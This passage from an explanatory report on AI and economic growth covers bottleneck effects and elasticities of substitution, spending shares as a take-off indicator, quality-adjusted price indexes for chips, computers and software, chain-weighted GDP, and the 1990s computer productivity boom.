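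Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this argument to AI in a 2019 paper. According to Jones and Tonetti, the three showed that bottlenecks could limit the effect of automation, but that growth could still explode if AI fully automated the production of both goods and ideas.

Jones and Tonetti ask what would happen if machines became infinitely productive at some tasks and the others stayed as they are. If the automated tasks account for a share s of all costs, and e is an elasticity below 1, output is multiplied by:

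(1 ÷ (1 − s))^(e ÷ (1 − e))

Software is about 2 percent of the US economy, so making it infinitely productive would raise output by 2 percent if the elasticity of substitution is 0.5 and by 6 percent if it is 0.75. For all mental work, which Jones and Tonetti take to be a third of the economy, the same calculation gives gains of about 19 percent at an elasticity of 0.3 (they report 18 percent), 50 percent at 0.5 and 238 percent at 0.75. These three results differ only because of the elasticity, since each assumes that AI is infinitely productive at mental work.

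A more precise estimate of the elasticity would help. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3 for substitution among tasks, based partly on studies of how easily firms replace labour with capital. Gechert and colleagues (2022) reviewed the evidence and argue for an average of 0.3, while Oberfield and Raval (2021) estimate 0.5 to 0.7 and Young (2025) about 0.4 to 0.5. Jones and Tonetti treat such figures as upper limits for substitution among tasks, because firms can also respond to cheaper machines by automating more tasks. Nordhaus found that consumer demand was generally inelastic across 89 categories of US spending between 1929 and 2012.

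These estimates all point to an elasticity below 1, but they come from a period when machines could take over only some kinds of work. They may be a poor guide to AI that could take over nearly all of it. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) calls the extent to which AI and the physical economy depend on each other "highly uncertain".

Past growth also seems to have depended more on how many tasks were automated than on how well machines did each one. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if American businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, while machines kept improving at the tasks they already did, at least 87 percent of TFP growth up to 2023 would not have occurred. This estimate is shaky because it relies on ChatGPT's judgments of which tasks firms had automated in each decade. It also ranges from 57 percent to an implausible 134 percent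 depending on the assumed elasticity. If firms had automated tasks only half as fast as ChatGPT judged, machines would have improved barely faster than people, and the argument would be much weaker.

### The spending share as an indicator

A fast-growing sector is unlikely to cause explosive growth in the whole economy by itself if its share of spending keeps falling. If its share rises while its prices fall, buyers are finding more uses for the product, and explosive growth across the economy is at least possible.

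One advantage of this test is that the share is spending on the sector divided by total spending, so it needs no deflator and errors in quality adjustment don't affect it. The test does require knowing whether prices are falling, but the direction of a price change is much easier to establish than its size.

A rise in a sector's share of income that lasts only a few years is weak evidence of a take-off, particularly during an investment boom. Jones and Tonetti report that the share of US private business income earned by computers rose from about 3.7 percent to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s. Someone applying the test in 1999 might have concluded that a take-off was beginning, but the share then fell to 3.0 percent, even though computing power continued to grow enormously.

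The test could also miss a take-off led by heavy industry. If machinery became more expensive at first, as Binder expects, its share of spending would rise along with its price, as it would in an ordinary shortage.

### New uses and new goods

A sector's share can change even if the underlying elasticity doesn't. Suppose the price of AI services falls by 30 percent in a year and buyers double the quantity they use, so spending rises by 40 percent. If the lower price caused the whole increase in quantity, the price elasticity of demand would be about 1.9. But if new uses would have raised demand by 50 percent even at the old price, the lower price would explain only a one-third increase in quantity, and the elasticity would be about 0.8. Once new uses emerged more slowly, further price cuts would shrink the sector's share.

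Rising incomes can have a similar effect. As people get richer, they spend a larger fraction of their income on some things, such as medicine, whatever happens to prices.

Trammell told Epoch AI that goods commonly go through a life cycle. A new product starts with a tiny share of spending because it is expensive and few people buy it. As it becomes cheaper, purchases grow faster than the price falls, so its share rises. Eventually people have about as much as they want, and further price cuts reduce the share, as happened with food. He knew of no good measurements of this pattern across products. If AI services are still early in this cycle, a rise in their share of spending shows only that they are new.

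In June 2026, Trammell and Alex Imas, an economist at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago, discussed an extreme version of this with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. In this scenario, AI and robots can make ordinary goods with no human labour anywhere in the supply chain. Production would soar, but people might tire of these goods so quickly that the value of each extra unit fell faster than the quantity rose. They would then spend most of their money on things that only people can provide, and automated goods would become a smaller share of the economy as AI improved.

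Imas expects such spending to go to what he calls the relational sector, where a human's involvement is part of what customers pay for. A clinic might automate all its paperwork, but its patients might still pay extra for a doctor to deliver the diagnosis. In one of his experiments, people offered much more for a unique art print made by a person than for one made by AI. When they learned there were 500 copies, their offers for the human print fell sharply, while those for the AI print didn't change.

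Trammell called the overall effect ambiguous, but he mainly predicts the opposite, because he expects new automated goods to keep appearing. He imagined a Mongolian economist centuries ago who expected people to get enough horses, yurts and yogurt and then spend everything on singers. People instead invented many other things to buy, and spending on singers stayed negligible. Patel suggested that this is already happening with computing, since an H100, an Nvidia AI chip, costs more to rent than three years ago even though better chips are now available.

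The disagreement is hard to settle today because economists, as Imas pointed out, lack good data on how consumer demand responds to prices. In his scenario, measured growth could slow even while machines made most goods abundant, because slow-growing human services would take up most spending. A falling share of spending on automated goods would therefore be evidence against a lasting take-off in measured growth, but not against a profound change in how people live.

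### If AI replaces labour in general

The bottleneck argument assumes that some sectors stay slow. If AI can do the work in those sectors too, total output can grow much more. In the worked example, if X grows 100-fold and Z grows tenfold, total output rises about 11-fold at an elasticity of 0.5, compared with 11 percent if Z does not grow. If both grow 100-fold, so does total output, whatever the elasticity.

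Jones and his co-authors accept this. In the fast scenario of Jones and Tonetti, all machines improve as quickly as those in the computer industry have, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always require people. In an updated version in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, growth reaches 13 percent around 2040. Growth in this scenario starts at more than double its actual rate, so the scenario is more useful as an illustration of how weak links delay an explosion than as a forecast.

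The dispute is therefore mostly about how long the weak links will last. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes much of the disagreement between economists and AI researchers to this question. In *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor expects automation to come sooner than Jones does, and so predicts growth of at least 30 percent by 2040. Jones and Tonetti, by contrast, list work that people may keep doing for decades, such as rewiring a renovated building or helping someone with dementia through a confused night. Conversable Economist adds that AI can't create more land or natural resources.

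Wachter and Wachter use investment to estimate how much AI could grow the economy. They assume that the largest technology companies will at least break even on their spending, and calculate that productivity in the AI sector would have to rise about 2.7-fold for that to happen. Depending on whether further jumps in productivity follow, AI's share of the economy would reach between 8 and 39 percent by 2030, and total output would grow by an extra 5 to 58 percentage points. These estimates depend on the investment paying off, and investors in earlier technology booms have been badly wrong.

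Weak links could also disappear suddenly. Trammell gave Epoch AI an example from Pamela Mishkin, then at OpenAI, who had to email him an explanation of an idea and later discuss it with him on a call. AI might have written the email faster, but writing it herself prepared her for the call. As long as AI couldn't handle the call, it saved her no time on either task. If much work is like this, productivity will barely change until AI can do a whole set of connected tasks, and then it will jump. Trammell also told Patel that people could eventually become the weak links. A company might then stop using them even for tasks they could still do, because they would slow down everything else.

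Early growth figures might not show how the economy will grow in the long run. In Jones and Tonetti's slower scenario, growth rises only to about 2.5 percent by 2075. They ran this scenario with all tasks eventually automated, with 3 percent never automated, and with human tasks dwindling but never disappearing. The three growth paths are indistinguishable for 75 years.

Figures for the slow sectors would be more informative. If output per hour rose quickly in elderly care, teaching or building repair without a loss of quality, AI would be removing the bottlenecks. AI suppliers' share of spending could fall during such a take-off, because very cheap AI might earn its makers little while its users' output rose sharply.

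Full automation might not end Baumol's cost disease altogether. In his interview with Epoch AI, Trammell suggested that spending could keep moving to the newest and most complex goods, which would be slow to produce even with machines, while older goods became almost free. Measured growth might then stay modest for a while, even though the world had already changed a great deal. He doubted that this would keep growth near today's rate indefinitely, and thought growth would more likely than not become about ten times faster within 50 years.

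## How do statisticians measure quality change in computers, chips and software?

The measured growth of a fast-improving industry depends heavily on its deflator. Suppose a $1,200 chip replaces a $1,000 chip and has twice the performance. Without quality adjustment, the price has risen by 20 percent. But buyers now pay $600 for the performance that used to cost $1,000, so the price of performance has fallen by 40 percent.

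If spending on chips rises from 100 to 150 over the same period, dividing by the unadjusted price gives real output of 125 (150 ÷ 1.2), which is growth of 25 percent. Dividing by the price of performance gives 250 (150 ÷ 0.6), which is growth of 150 percent.

Ignoring quality improvements understates growth in computers, chips and software, but a chip that is twice as fast isn't necessarily worth twice as much. Statisticians value such improvements in several ways, and these methods produce very different estimates for chips and computers.

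### Following the same models

The simplest method is a matched-model index, which tracks each model on sale in both periods and averages the price changes. This follows the guidance in the IMF's manual on producer prices that statisticians should compare the prices of two items directly only if the items are essentially the same. If a laptop model costs $900 in January and $810 in February, its price has fallen by 10 percent, and statisticians don't need to estimate the value of its memory or screen.

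Better models affect such an index only indirectly. When a faster chip comes out at the price of an old one, the maker normally has to cut the old chip's price to keep selling it, and the index records the cut. *How Fast Are Semiconductor Prices Falling?* (Byrne, Oliner and Sichel, 2017) found that every desktop processor Intel introduced in 2000 and 2001 fell in price within four quarters. Prices fell that soon for only about 60 percent of the models introduced from 2004 to 2009, and for about 20 percent of those introduced from 2010 to 2012.

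A matched-model index misses quality improvements if old models keep their prices until they disappear. Adams and Sawyer (2024), in *Hedonic Price Indexes under Static Pricing*, give the example of Intel's i5-6400 processor, which cost $182. In 2017 Intel replaced it with the i5-7400, which had an 11 percent higher base speed and cost the same. Neither chip's price changed, so the index would stay flat. In their data, no continuing Intel chip changed price between the second quarter of 2015 and the first quarter of 2018.

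When one product replaces another, statisticians have several options, which Schneider lists in *Quality Adjustment Overview*, a presentation for the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), the agency that compiles the main US price indexes. If the products are comparable, statisticians count the whole price difference as a price change. If the products differ in a measurable way, statisticians can estimate the value of the difference from production costs or a regression. Otherwise they can impute a price change, for example by assuming that the price moved as it did for similar products. Imputation is convenient, but it carries over any failure to measure quality in those similar products.

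### Hedonic regression

A hedonic index uses the prices of many models to estimate what buyers pay for each feature. In an old BLS regression for computers, published in *Quality-Adjusting Computer Prices in the Producer Price Index*, each extra megabyte of memory added $1.686 to the price. Suppose a $1,050 computer with 64 more megabytes replaced a $1,000 one. The extra memory would be worth about $108, so the new machine's comparable price would be $942, about 6 percent less than the old one's.

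Byrne and his co-authors estimated price changes directly from a regression of this form:

ln(price) = a + b × ln(performance) + d × (second year) + error

They pooled the prices of Intel desktop processors from two consecutive years. The variable "second year" is 1 for prices from the later year and 0 for those from the earlier year. The performance data come from SPEC, a non-profit that times computers on tasks such as word processing and speech recognition.

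The coefficient b measures how much more a faster chip costs. For 2009 and 2010 it was 2.57, so a chip that was 10 percent faster cost about 28 percent more. The coefficient d was −0.438, so a chip of given performance cost about 35 percent less in 2010 than in 2009. The regression doesn't require the same model in both years, so it can capture a price fall that comes entirely from new models.

Their preferred index uses only the prices from each chip's first four quarters on the market, because later list prices would be misleading under either of two possible explanations. Nobody outside Intel knows whether it gave large customers growing discounts on older chips without changing the list price, or charged the list price and sold few of them.

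The table compares this index with the alternatives. The official index is the BLS's producer price index for microprocessors, which at the time used the matched-model method. "Technical features" means the regression used clock speed, the number of cores and similar characteristics instead of SPEC scores.

| Average price change per year | 2000–2004 | 2004–2009 | 2009–2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official index | −48% | −26% | −6% |
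| SPEC performance, early prices | −42% | −46% | −42% |
| SPEC performance, all prices | −40% | −42% | −27% |
| Technical features, early prices | −41% | −18% | −14% |

From 2009 to 2013, chip prices would fall by 22 percent at the official rate and by 89 percent at the preferred rate. For the same spending, the preferred rate would make real chip output in 2013 about seven times as high relative to 2009 as the official rate would.

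The indexes that use technical features slow down almost as much as the official one, and the economist Kenneth Flamm obtained broadly similar results with this method. Until the early 2000s, chips improved largely by running at higher clock speeds. Heat then made further increases difficult, so Intel put several cores on each chip. SPEC scores kept rising, by about 29 percent a year from 2004 to 2013, but a regression that relied on clock speed and related features missed much of the gain. Byrne and colleagues argue that anyone who prefers the technical index must believe that chips improved very little or that buyers placed little value on the improvement.

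That is a strong argument against the official 6 percent, but the 42 percent figure is less certain. The preferred index fell about 64 percent between 2010 and 2011, and an average of about 32 percent in the other three years. A study of laptop chips by Sophie Sun, which Byrne and his co-authors cite, found declines of 20 to 30 percent a year, with a slowdown after 2010.

The rate also depends on how steeply prices rise with performance. The opening example assumed a coefficient of 1, meaning that price rises in proportion to performance. With a coefficient of 2.57, a chip with twice the performance should cost about six times as much, so the $1,200 chip would represent a price fall of about 80 percent instead of 40 percent. The estimated coefficient was close to 1 in the first three regressions, for 2000 to 2003, and between about 2 and 4 in every later one. A rapid fall in a hedonic index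 can therefore partly reflect the high premium that buyers pay for the fastest chips.

Byrne and his co-authors calculate that their index would leave US real GDP growth little changed, because most processors are intermediate inputs. It would mainly shift measured gains between industries. Chipmakers' real output would grow faster, but so would computer makers' real inputs, so computer makers' measured productivity would grow more slowly.

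### The cost of a computation

A performance-based index measures the cost of doing a fixed task, so statisticians don't need to infer the value of features from market prices. The longest study of this kind, *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus, 2007), compared 253 devices, from mechanical calculators to modern computers, with calculation by hand. Its unit of computing power is roughly the ability to add two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiply two in 80 seconds.

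No single test suits every machine, so Nordhaus linked several: addition speed for early machines, formulas that included memory and word length for later ones, and modern benchmarks for the most recent. To check whether errors had built up across the links, he had an ordinary Dell computer do a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications. The computer was 470 billion times as powerful as a person on this direct test and 410 billion times as powerful on the linked scale, which is close given the number of links.

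Adjusted for general inflation, the cost of a computation fell by a factor of about seven trillion between 1850 and 2006. Almost all of the fall came after about 1944. The decline averaged 31 percent a year from 1945 to 1980 and 47 percent a year after that, converted from the reported logarithmic rates. Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, extended the analysis to newer types of chips and cloud computing and found that costs kept falling rapidly but that the decline had slowed since the mid-2010s.

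Adjusted for general inflation, Nordhaus's measure fell by about 44 percent a year from 1990 to 2002, while the official Bureau of Economic Analysis index for computers and peripherals fell by about 16 percent a year from 1990 to 2004. One reason for the gap is that the official regressions contained no direct measure of performance.

The two measures also cover different products. In late 2005, a Dell desktop cost $809, of which $218, or 27 percent, was for the processor. The rest was for the drives, ports, case, software and assembly. If processors became 44 percent cheaper each year and everything else became 10 percent cheaper (an invented figure), the whole machine would become about 19 percent cheaper, close to the official rate. The slower index may therefore measure the price of computers correctly, even if the faster one is right for computation. For AI, an index of the cost of a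 calculation will similarly fall faster than the cost of a data centre, which also needs buildings, cooling and power equipment.

### Does better performance mean more value?

Benchmarks don't weight tasks by their economic importance. The SPEC test that Nordhaus used included a quantum physics problem, which he notes is probably not something families use their computers for. Different benchmarks can also give different results. For the same 30 machines over 11 months, one showed performance per dollar improving by 46 percent a year and another by 27 percent, though the sample was too small to estimate either rate precisely.

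Even a perfect benchmark wouldn't show how much users gain. As computing becomes cheaper, people use it for less valuable things, and Nordhaus thinks the value of an extra computation has probably fallen about as fast as its cost. A person who mostly writes letters gains little from a processor that is twice as fast. This is also why falling chip prices had so little effect on the economy for decades. Computers, software and office equipment still made up only 2.3 percent of the US capital stock in 2000, up from 0.1 percent in 1945.

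The best evidence on the other side is that buyers pay more for speed, since faster chips cost significantly more in every regression that Byrne and his co-authors ran with SPEC scores alone. Adams and Sawyer found no premium for higher scores on a different benchmark, PassMark, once they had accounted for cores, threads, memory and clock speed. In one version of their regression, higher scores were associated with lower prices. Those features already capture most of what PassMark measures, so a regression can't separate their effects well, and the result doesn't show that buyers are indifferent to performance. Byrne and his co-authors had the same problem when they included both SPEC scores and chip features.

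Both sides can be right, because they are concerned with different quantities. A deflator for chips should measure how much computing the industry supplies, and performance is a reasonable guide to that, but it can't show how much better off users are. A rapid fall in the price of performance is therefore good evidence of progress in the chip industry but weak evidence of faster growth across the economy.

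Prices can also move for reasons unrelated to technology. If a shortage lets chipmakers raise their profit margins, quality-adjusted prices may stop falling even while chips improve as fast as before. Aizcorbe, Oliner and Sichel warn researchers against using chip prices to measure technological progress, even over fairly long periods.

### New goods

All these methods work poorly when a product does something no earlier product could do. Before the first mobile phone went on sale, it had no price to compare with. In theory, economists can substitute the reservation price, the lowest price at which nobody would buy the product, for the missing price. Suppose nobody would pay more than $5,000 for a new device, and it first sells for $1,000. Buyers gain from the difference, but an index that starts at $1,000 leaves that gain out. If statisticians take several years to add the device, they also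 miss the rapid price falls that often follow a launch.

Such omissions can cause large errors. *Measuring the AI Economy* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026) cites a 1999 study by the economist Jerry Hausman, who found that leaving out mobile phones had biased the US consumer price index for telecommunications upward by about 2.3 percentage points a year.

Hedonic regressions can't solve this problem, because they can value a feature only if some products on the market already have it. Performance tests can't either, because each generation of benchmarks includes only tasks that the computers of its time could do. Nordhaus points out that a price index based on today's tasks would have fallen even faster than his, since many of those tasks were impossible a century ago at any price.

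Trammell gave Epoch AI a more basic reason to doubt that one number can describe such changes. In his example, medieval nomads consume only horses. Ten horses count as twice as much real consumption as five, so with enough horses, the nomads' measured consumption would exceed that of a middle-class American today. Yet they might prefer the American's goods to any number of horses.

### What US agencies do now

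The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) has since moved much closer to the method Byrne and his co-authors recommend. Sawyer and So write in *A new approach for quality adjusting PPI microprocessors* (2018) that the debate about bias guided this work. Starting with the January 2018 figures, the agency has estimated prices for desktop processors with a hedonic regression on two neighbouring quarters, which it reruns each quarter (BLS, *PPI Introduces Hedonic Price Estimation for Integrated Microcircuits Indexes*, 2018). The regression always includes the PassMark score, and the agency chooses the other features with a statistical test of predictive accuracy. According to Adams and Sawyer, the agency leaves out chips more than 15 months old.

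Small samples make the quarterly estimates imprecise. The first regression used 81 prices and showed a rise of 0.7 percent, but the margin of error ran from a fall of about 11 percent to a rise of about 13 percent. A steady decline of 42 percent a year is about 13 percent a quarter, so one estimate is barely enough to distinguish very rapid progress from none. Adams and Sawyer tested several hedonic methods on simulated data and found that the agency's simple method was the most reliable for samples this small, although it may be more biased than the others.

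The Federal Reserve uses its own processor price index to calculate industrial production. It switched to hedonic estimates for the years after 2006. Comparing its chip figures with other official series requires checking which price index each one uses.

**Computers and servers.** According to Nordhaus, the BLS stopped using its regression for desktop computers after 2003 and began valuing changes in components with prices from the internet. It publishes a separate producer price index for servers, which fell 3.9 percent in May 2023, according to TechTarget's *Server prices drop while cloud costs rise in PPI data*.

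Computer prices in the US national accounts fell by about 14 percent a year between 1978 and 1989, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Final sales of computers (chain-type price index)*. By contrast, the bureau's price index for computers bought in the United States, in its *Gross domestic purchases* series, was almost the same in 2025 as in 2021. Its price index for business investment in computers, in *Private fixed investment, chained price index*, was 5 percent higher in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, and 8 percent higher than in 2017.

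Shortages during the AI boom may explain much of the recent rise in measured prices, but too little quality adjustment would look the same in the data. The difference affects estimates of sector growth. If spending on computers rises by 40 percent and prices rise by 5 percent, real investment rises by a third. If the true quality-adjusted price instead falls by 20 percent, the same spending means real investment rises by 75 percent.

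Cloud computing customers rent computing power by the hour, and providers often improve the service without changing the price. In November 2017, Amazon announced a new generation of rented machines that performed 14 percent better than the old ones at the same price, so the price per unit of performance fell by about 12 percent. If the BLS assumes that a new service's price has changed by the same percentage as the prices of similar services, and those prices haven't changed, it records no price change.

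The Bureau of Labor Statistics has been developing a hedonic model for cloud services, according to its paper *Hedonic price adjustment techniques*. Its *Producer Price Index by Industry* for data processing and hosting, which includes cloud services, was 23 percent higher in April 2026 than in December 2000. The industry also sells labour-intensive services such as payroll processing, so its prices needn't follow the cost of computing. Still, the index differs so much from Nordhaus's figures for the cost of computing that it is a poor basis for judging how fast cloud output is growing.

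Software has no natural unit of performance. A new version may run no faster but save its users hours of work, and an extra feature may be useless to most of them. Companies also write a lot of software for their own use, which statisticians value largely at cost, as they do in-house research. If programmers using AI produced the same software in half the hours, a measure based on cost could fall by half. An early productivity gain from AI could therefore look like a decline in software investment.

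The fund manager GSFM reports in *Computer Software And Accessories Impact On Core PCE Inflation* (2026) that the official US price index for computer software and accessories had its largest increases ever in the six months to April 2026. The category makes up 5 percent of core consumer goods, which exclude food and energy, but accounted for 60 percent of their inflation. GSFM attributes the rise to demand for AI and computing capacity. Because the category includes accessories, scarce hardware may have contributed more to the rise than software did.

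Korinek and McKelvey note that statistical agencies adjust for quality cautiously, and even price declines of 20 to 30 percent a year are unusual in official figures. Their price index for AI models falls far faster, although they acknowledge that better benchmark scores may not bring equal economic value.

### Why real shares don't add up

Once statisticians have a price index for each product, they have to combine the products into a total. The fall in computer prices makes it unworkable to value every year's output at the prices of one fixed year. The computer price index fell from 41,957 in 1978 to 100 in 2017, so computers that cost $1 billion in 2017 would have cost about $420 billion at 1978 prices.

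Suppose an economy spends $10 on computers and $90 on everything else. Each year the quantity of computers doubles and their price halves, while nothing else changes. Spending stays at $100 throughout. The growth of real output over ten years then depends almost entirely on the choice of prices:

| Prices used | Output after ten years, if 1 at the start |
|---|---|
| First year's prices | 103 |
| Last year's prices | 1.11 |
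| Chain weighting | 2.08 |

Chain weighting updates the prices every year, so each year's growth reflects what people were buying at about that time. For each pair of neighbouring years, statisticians calculate growth once at the earlier year's prices and once at the later year's, and take the geometric mean. In this example the two rates are 10 percent and 5.3 percent, which gives 7.6 percent. They then multiply the yearly results together.

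With this method, however, the parts no longer add up to the total. In the last year's dollars, real output in the first year is 100 ÷ 2.08, or about $48. But in those same dollars, the first year's computers are worth one cent and everything else is worth $90, or 187 percent of the total. Each product has its own price index, and the total has another that averages them with changing weights, so the parts add up to the total only around the reference year.

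A statement that computers have grown from 1 to 5 percent of real GDP therefore has no clear meaning. Shares of current spending do add up, and so do the contributions to growth that the Bureau of Economic Analysis publishes. When a sector grows very fast, multiplying its initial share by its growth rate only approximates its contribution. In the example, this method gives computers a contribution of 10 percentage points a year, while chain weighting gives 7.6.

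Chained growth can even depend on the order in which outputs grow. Suppose tea lovers have most of the money in one decade, so tea accounts for 80 percent of spending, and coffee lovers have most of it in the next, when coffee accounts for 80 percent. Over the two decades, output of both tea and coffee doubles. If tea output doubles in the first decade and coffee output in the second, real output roughly triples. If coffee output doubles first, real output rises by only about a third.

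Trammell concluded from cases like this that real GDP "is not a quantity". He told Epoch AI that growth between the same start and finish could come out at any figure, depending on the order of events, unless everyone has the same unchanging tastes and spends the same fraction of income on each good at every level of wealth. His interviewer, Anson Ho, replied that physicists still call work a quantity, although it also depends on the path taken.

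Spending shares usually change too little over a year or two for this to matter much. They could change quickly during a take-off, and two countries that ended up with identical goods might then have very different measured real growth.

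## In what order did sectors speed up during the computer boom?

Computer and chip makers sped up first, about two decades before other sectors. Their productivity was already rising very fast in the 1970s and 1980s, while overall US productivity grew slowly. After 1995, American businesses bought computers at a much faster pace, and productivity growth picked up in retail, wholesale and, less certainly, finance. The speed-up was over by about 2005, and even at its height it only returned overall productivity growth to roughly its post-war rate.

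The computer boom has more detailed data on individual industries than any other technology boom, so it is the best available test of whether sector data can give early warning.

### The Solow paradox

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow observed that one could "see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics", as Chicago Booth's *Why Hasn’t Technology Sped Up Productivity?* recounts. Labour productivity in US business outside farming grew 2.87 percent a year from 1947 to 1973 but only 1.35 percent a year from 1973 to 1995, according to Stiroh (2001) in *Information Technology and the U.S. Productivity Revival*. *Information Technology and Economic Performance*, by Dedrick, Gurbaxani and Kraemer, reviews more than 50 articles and reports that studies in the 1980s found no link between computer investment and US productivity, while later studies consistently found one.

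One explanation is that there were too few computers to add much to growth. *The Resurgence of Growth in the Late 1990s* (Oliner and Sichel, 2000) estimates that the stock of computer hardware grew by 17.5 percent a year from 1991 to 1995, but that hardware earned only 1.4 percent of business income. Hardware therefore added about a quarter of a percentage point a year to growth (0.014 × 17.5).

*Raising the Speed Limit* (Jorgenson and Stiroh, 2000) suggests another explanation, that some gains may have gone unrecorded because output is hard to measure in finance and other services, which used computers heavily. The economist Robert Gordon doubted that there were many gains to record. He thought companies might be using computers to defend their market share or duplicate existing work, and that staff might be using them for entertainment.

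Michael Kiley of the Federal Reserve went further and argued that the disruption from installing computers reduced growth by roughly 0.3 percentage points a year. Oliner and Sichel object that in his model the costs of training and support fall sharply once computer purchases slow, even though mature systems also need a lot of upkeep.

The small stock of computers can explain most of the paradox even if computers were useful. It doesn't fully explain the increase in hardware's contribution in the late 1990s, which came mostly from faster growth of the stock. That growth doubled to 36 percent a year, while hardware's share of income rose only to 1.8 percent.

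### Making computers and using them

Computers can raise labour productivity in two ways. Computer and chip makers can get more computing power from the same inputs, which raises their total factor productivity (TFP) and therefore the economy's. Other industries can give each worker more computing power, which raises output per hour but not TFP.

To estimate the second effect, Oliner and Sichel multiplied the growth of each kind of capital per hour worked by its share of income. Nobody can observe what a company earns from its computers, so they assumed that all kinds of capital earn the same return after costs, about 4 percent in 1997. A personal computer also lost about 30 percent of its value each year to depreciation and another 34 percent as new computers became cheaper, so it had to earn 68 percent of its value each year to be worth buying. That is why a small stock of computers can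 noticeably affect growth.

They used prices to estimate the first effect. If chips become much cheaper relative to other products while chipmakers' input costs don't, chipmakers must be producing more with the same inputs, or they would go out of business. The estimates therefore depend on accurate price indexes. Shrinking profit margins could also have lowered chip prices, but Intel's average margin rose from 20 percent in 1990–95 to 25 percent in 1996–99.

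| Growth per year | 1974–1990 | 1991–1995 | 1996–1999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TFP in chipmaking | 30.9% | 22.7% | 45.0% |
| TFP in computer making | 11.6% | 11.6% | 16.3% |
| Stock of computer hardware | 31.4% | 17.5% | 36.0% |
| TFP in other business | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.6% |
| Labour productivity in all business | 1.4% | 1.6% | 2.7% |

Labour productivity growth rose by 1.05 percentage points between the first and second halves of the 1990s. Oliner and Sichel attribute 0.46 points to the use of more hardware, software and communications equipment, and 0.26 points to more efficient production of computers and the chips inside them. Together, these two contributions account for about two thirds of the acceleration. Chips for other products added 0.11 points, and TFP in the rest of business added 0.32. The net effect of other capital and workers' skills was slightly negative.

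Jorgenson and Stiroh used a broader measure of output, which includes the services people get from homes and durable goods they own. They found that TFP growth rose from 0.36 percent a year in 1990–95 to 0.99 percent in 1995–98. Information technology producers' contribution rose from 0.25 to 0.44 percentage points, so most of the acceleration came from other industries.

That division is sensitive to the deflators. When they assumed that software and communications equipment had become cheaper much faster than official figures showed, the producers' contribution in 1995–98 rose to 0.86 points, all of TFP growth. The contribution of other industries still improved, but only from −0.41 to −0.01 points.

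Growth accounting can't show that the computers were useful, because it assumes that they earn a normal return. As Stiroh points out, it would count them as contributing to growth even if companies bought them and never switched them on. He therefore looked for separate evidence in the industries that used them.

### Retail, wholesale and finance

Stiroh compared productivity growth in 61 industries before and after 1995, using output per full-time worker. The table shows his results for some of the broader sectors.

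| Sector | Growth per year, 1987–1995 | Growth per year, 1995–1999 |
|---|---|---|
| Durable goods manufacturing | 4.0% | 6.5% |
| Retail | 1.0% | 3.0% |
| Wholesale | 3.2% | 4.2% |
| Services | 0.4% | 1.2% |
| Finance, insurance and real estate | 2.3% | 2.9% |
| Construction | −0.9% | −0.8% |
| Mining | 3.1% | 2.5% |

Durable goods manufacturing, which includes computers and chips, sped up the most, followed by retail. The figures for finance are less reliable, because the large gains among securities brokers and investment offices may come from how statisticians measure their output.

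Stiroh classed industries as heavy users of information technology if it made up an above-median share of their capital in 1995. Their productivity growth increased by 1.4 percentage points more than that of other industries, where it hardly increased. Without the two industries that produced the technology and two unusual financial ones, the gap shrinks to 1.1 points and is no longer statistically significant.

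Even so, the 26 heavy users outside computer and electronics production contributed 1.19 points of a 1.36-point acceleration in the private economy. The two producing industries contributed 0.28 points, and the other 33 industries subtracted 0.27. The heavy users made up about two thirds of the economy, so they would have contributed a lot to any general improvement, but they contributed more than their size alone would explain.

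Gordon attributed much of the acceleration to the business cycle, since companies use their workers and machines more fully in a boom. He estimated that underlying productivity growth outside durable goods manufacturing had improved by only 0.04 points, out of a measured improvement of 0.86. Stiroh replied that a boom should have helped industries whether or not they used many computers. The 2001 recession provided further evidence against Gordon, because US productivity still rose by 4.7 percent over the four quarters to June 2002, according to UNU-WIDER's *Productivity, IT, and the New Economy*.

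Stiroh's averages suggest that investment came before the gains, though they can't show whether retailers sped up in 1996 or 1999. An industry whose computing and communications capital per worker grew 10 percentage points a year faster than another's in 1990–95 typically had productivity growth about 1.6 points a year higher in 1995–99. The estimate accounts for earlier productivity growth and other inputs, and no other kind of capital predicted faster growth. Companies may have bought computers because they expected to do well, so the investment may not have caused the whole difference, but it could still have been a useful leading indicator.

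### How one industry can dominate a total

*Measuring Manufacturing*, by Houseman, Bartik and Sturgeon, found that a single segment, computers and electronic products, drove the growth in US manufacturing's real output. Total manufacturing output grew faster than GDP except in recessions, so many people concluded that the sector was healthy and that automation explained most of the 30 percent fall in factory jobs after 2000. In the rest of manufacturing, however, real value added grew by just 1.2 percent a year from 1997 to 2007, and in 2010 it was about 6 percent lower than at the start of the decade, according to Angry Bear's *Is the Growth of Manufacturing Production a Mirage?* (2012).

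The computer industry accounted for only about 12 percent of manufacturing's value added, Susan Houseman told fedgazette, a publication of the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis. If, for illustration, the industry's real output grows by 20 percent a year and the rest of manufacturing grows by 1.2 percent, it contributes 2.4 percentage points of growth (0.12 × 20) and the rest contributes about 1.1. Manufacturing as a whole then grows by about 3.5 percent, with more than two thirds of that growth coming from the computer industry.

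Most of the computer industry's real growth came from falling quality-adjusted prices. IndustryWeek's *No, American Manufacturing Isn't Really Booming* puts the industry's value added at 45 percent above its 1997 level in current dollars and 699 percent above it after adjusting for prices, which implies that prices fell by about 82 percent. Computing power did increase enormously, but that increase doesn't show how productive furniture makers or steel mills had become. Tests for a take-off in manufacturing should therefore measure growth both with and without computers and chips.

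### The productivity J-curve

*The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) argues that new technologies can lower measured productivity before they raise it. To benefit from computers, companies have to redesign procedures, train workers and adapt software. This work is an investment that pays off later, but statisticians leave much of it out when they measure output.

Suppose a company has 100 workers, who each produce one unit a year. It buys computers and assigns five workers to redesign its procedures. Output falls to 95 units with the same number of workers, so measured productivity falls by 5 percent. If statisticians counted the new procedures as an investment worth five units, output would still be 100.

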